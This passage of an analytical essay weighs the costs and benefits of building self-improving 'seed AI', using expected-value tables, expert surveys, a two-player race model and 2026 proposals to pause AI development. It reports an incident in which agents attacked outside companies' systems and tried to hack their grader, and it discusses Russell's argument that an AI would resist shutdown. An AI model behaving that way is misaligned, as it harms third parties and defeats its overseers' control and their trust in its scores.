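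Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and to profit if others expect it too. The sample is too small to separate these explanations. Both studies also predate the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

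Doubt among researchers no longer seems to hold back much money. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general AI. Companies went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on scaling anyway. By contrast, Rosenblatt believed in his machine and ARPA did not. In both cases, the size of the effort followed the opinion of the funders, who for scaling were a small number of executives and investors.

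Some investors now fund companies whose stated goal is self-improving AI. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had used AI to lay out chips at Google, started Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. They plan to use AI to design better chips, then use those chips to train better AI. In January 2026, they raised $300 million, about 3,000 times what Yudkowsky thought would be enough to begin. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to automate AI research itself, raised hundreds of millions of dollars within months of its founding. If companies with this much money and conviction fail, it will be hard to attribute their failure to other people's disbelief.

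## Whether fewer attempts at seed AI would be a loss

If disbelief discourages people from building a seed AI, the world loses only if a working one would have done more good than harm. The earlier calculation assumed it would, because it counted every success as a gain.

### Adding harm to the calculation

Let h be the chance that a successful seed AI does harm, and D the size of that harm. The attempt then pays only if

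p × q × [(1 − h) × V − h × D] > C.

Suppose V is still 1,000 and a disaster would be ten times as bad as a success would be good, so D is 10,000. If h is 0.1, the expected benefit is 900 and the expected harm is 1,000. The bracket is −100, so no value of p makes the attempt worthwhile. A higher p makes the attempt worse, because a project more likely to work is also more likely to do damage.

The table keeps the earlier values of 0.2 for q and 5 for C.

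| Chance of harm, h | Size of harm, D | Value of the bracket | The attempt pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 890 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 450 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 3.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | −100 | never |
| 1% | 100,000 | −10 | never |

The last row has the same weakness as the case for perpetual motion, because a critic can rule out any project by making D large enough. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), a reader called Alex U objected that such reasoning could have delayed the water wheel, since it had some tiny chance of leading to humanity's downfall. Critics of seed AI therefore need evidence that h is substantial, as well as a large D.

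### Which numbers people dispute

Most of the disagreement is about h. The philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers for a 2014 book on superintelligence. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell, reports that more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or worse. If D is 10,000, the bracket is negative whenever h is above about 9%. But these were opinions about machines that didn't exist yet, and "bad on balance" includes outcomes much milder than the disaster in the example.

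The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), gave a reason to expect harm. He argued that people can't specify everything they care about, so a machine pursuing a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever they left out. He also argued that it will resist being switched off, because it can't reach its objective if it is off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody built one in. Russell replied that nobody would need to build one in, since staying on helps with almost any objective.

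An incident in 2026 supports part of Russell's argument. While trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, so the incident is better evidence that AI systems pursue goals in unwanted ways than that this behavior would lead to catastrophe.

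Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that h depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Careful work surely lowers h, but there is dispute over whether it lowers h enough for a machine far more capable than its makers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that it does without arguing for it.

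Anthropic considers two possible results of AI systems building their own successors. The models might find solutions to the safety problem that people have missed, or the rare faults in today's models might compound with each generation until people lose control.

### What a delay would cost

People who want faster AI research expect V to be enormous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Delay also harms people, and warnings about AI often leave them out. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook complained about this omission, citing the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent.

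About 60 million people die each year. If AI research could save a tenth of them, postponing its results by one year would mean 6 million more deaths. That is a serious argument against delaying without good reason. But the world has more than 8 billion people, so if a year's delay lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by just 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than 8 million lives on average. On these numbers, rushing is justified only if a delay would barely improve safety.

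Some delays might do almost nothing to reduce the risk. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were so weak that researchers could not have learned much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

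The benefits may also arrive more slowly than the research. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. An accident can also destroy benefits that a slower approach would have delivered. Russell gives the example of nuclear power, where the world added new capacity from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl disaster.

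### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky went from trying to build a seed AI to opposing its construction. He never decided that it was impossible, but he changed his estimate of h. *Rationality Reading Group*, a guide to his essays, summarizes his explanation for his early confidence: people had rewarded him for believing that intelligence matters more than experience or wisdom, which led him to dismiss the danger from most kinds of smarter-than-human AI.

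By June 2001, Yudkowsky was taking the danger seriously but still planning to build an AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that would make an AI benevolent. Around late 2002, he concluded that he didn't know enough to go ahead and, by his 2008 account, had to stop and say "I'm not ready". LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the whole change to roughly 2000–2003.

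Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on the 2008 essay. He expected making AI safe to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race and have little effect on the future. He also thought people who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important problems. Yudkowsky replied that requiring safety rules out most designs from the start, so safety can't be added to a finished AI as a module. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in getting to a bad outcome sooner.

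DeepMind's success showed that Legg was right about the race. His point about concrete designs also resembles Amodei's reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have been too early. But Nesov's objection still applies to a winner who hasn't solved the safety problem.

Yudkowsky became more pessimistic over time. In Horgan's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined moving AI research to an island, so that publishing results wouldn't automatically bring the end of the world closer. He saw no hope of this happening and doubted that any law could delay AI for long. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies an h close to 1. Researchers at his institute now propose legal limits, though. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues outline an international agreement, led by the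 United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's safe applications available.

Yudkowsky's reversal is weak evidence about h, because he is only one person and was also confident before it. But he opposes seed AI because he expects it to work, so his opposition can't be a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense.

### If nobody expects success, nobody prepares

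A second drawback of assuming that a seed AI is impossible is that nobody prepares for one. In the example, suppose that p is 5%, somebody makes an attempt anyway, and safety research beforehand could cut h from 10% to 5%. That would raise the bracket by 550, so the research is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 550 = 5.5, slightly more than the cost of the attempt. Someone who sets p to zero would see no reason to fund the research.

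Russell has made this argument for years, mainly against other AI researchers. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a 2016 report by a panel of AI researchers, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this in the report, and wrote that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". He and Dafoe cite the precedent of Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine".

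Szilard's idea took years to become usable, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. He writes that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows in advance how long a solution will take. Russell once wrote that there were probably decades left to plan for superintelligent machines, which looks optimistic now that AI is speeding up AI research.

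A general belief that seed AI is impossible discourages both attempts to build it and research into making it safe. Suppose that years of safety research could cut h from 10% to 2%, which would raise the bracket from −100 to 780. Discouraging attempts until that research was finished would then be a benefit, but discouraging the research itself would be a loss.

Announcing that seed AI is possible is also risky, because the news may attract people who want to build it first. The bombing of Hiroshima had that effect on governments, and Altman says Yudkowsky had it on the founders of OpenAI. Anthropic faces the same problem. Amodei says that leading the industry helps his company spread good safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence leads others to race too.

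This was a better reason for silence in 2000 than it is now, when several start-ups advertise self-improving AI as their goal. People can still warn about a danger without publishing the methods, as METR did in its redacted assessment of Anthropic.

### When a rival faces the same choice

Most developers don't decide alone whether to start. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) models the decision as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. A player who starts recursive self-improvement gains 1. Each start also causes expected damage of r to both players. If both start, the expected damage to each player may add up to 2r, or it may stay at r if self-improving AI is either always disastrous or never disastrous and nobody knows which.

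| Risk | Only one starts (starter, rival) | Both start (each) | Best choice for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, adds up | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/2 | Start |
| r = 3/4, adds up | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2 | Start, although both would be better off if neither did |
| r = 3/2, adds up | −1/2, −3/2 | −2 | Don't start |
| r = 3/2, doesn't add up | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2 | Do what the rival does |

If neither starts, both get 0. The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is how people often describe the race between AI companies. When damage adds up, the dilemma arises only if r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is lower, both players gain from starting, and if it is higher, starting hurts even the player who starts.

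The last row fits a common excuse for racing, that the rival will do it anyway. Conitzer compares it to two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But if one already does, a flammable house will burn down regardless, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer thinks people could drift into this situation out of habit, after years of lighting candles too small to start a fire. He thinks they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

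The model doesn't allow for players disagreeing about r, which makes coordination harder. Suppose one company believes r is 1/4 and its rival believes it is 3/2. The first will start whatever the rival does. If the damage from their attempts isn't additive, the rival's best response is to start as well, even though it expects a disaster, so one optimistic company is enough to set off the race.

Conitzer doubts that anyone can estimate r yet. At an October 2026 event on AI safety, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in software to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that people were imagining different outcomes. Some expected a stronger version of today's AI, others machines that act independently in the physical world, and others machines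 whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

### Slowing down while expecting success

Some developers now argue for slowing down because they think recursive self-improvement is feasible. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development that every participant could verify, and said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a pause would require several companies in several countries, and agreement on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would mostly change who was in the lead. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't consider Anthropic's proposal a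 genuine call to slow down.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The same month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits.

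Anthropic then slowed down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

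Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small in his model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He expects that if the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

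Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from models developed by his organization, the AI Futures Project. But they suggest that Amodei's proposed waiting period would add much less than the year or two he hopes for.

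The six weeks are meant to lower h, but a forecast of dates can't show whether they will. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, which is why Adler and others want verification.

Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. Another reader, RogerDearnaley, illustrated Anthropic's reasoning with made-up numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic lowers the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. But even with Anthropic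 in the lead, there would be a 20% chance that things go badly, so an agreement that slowed everyone down could still be very valuable.
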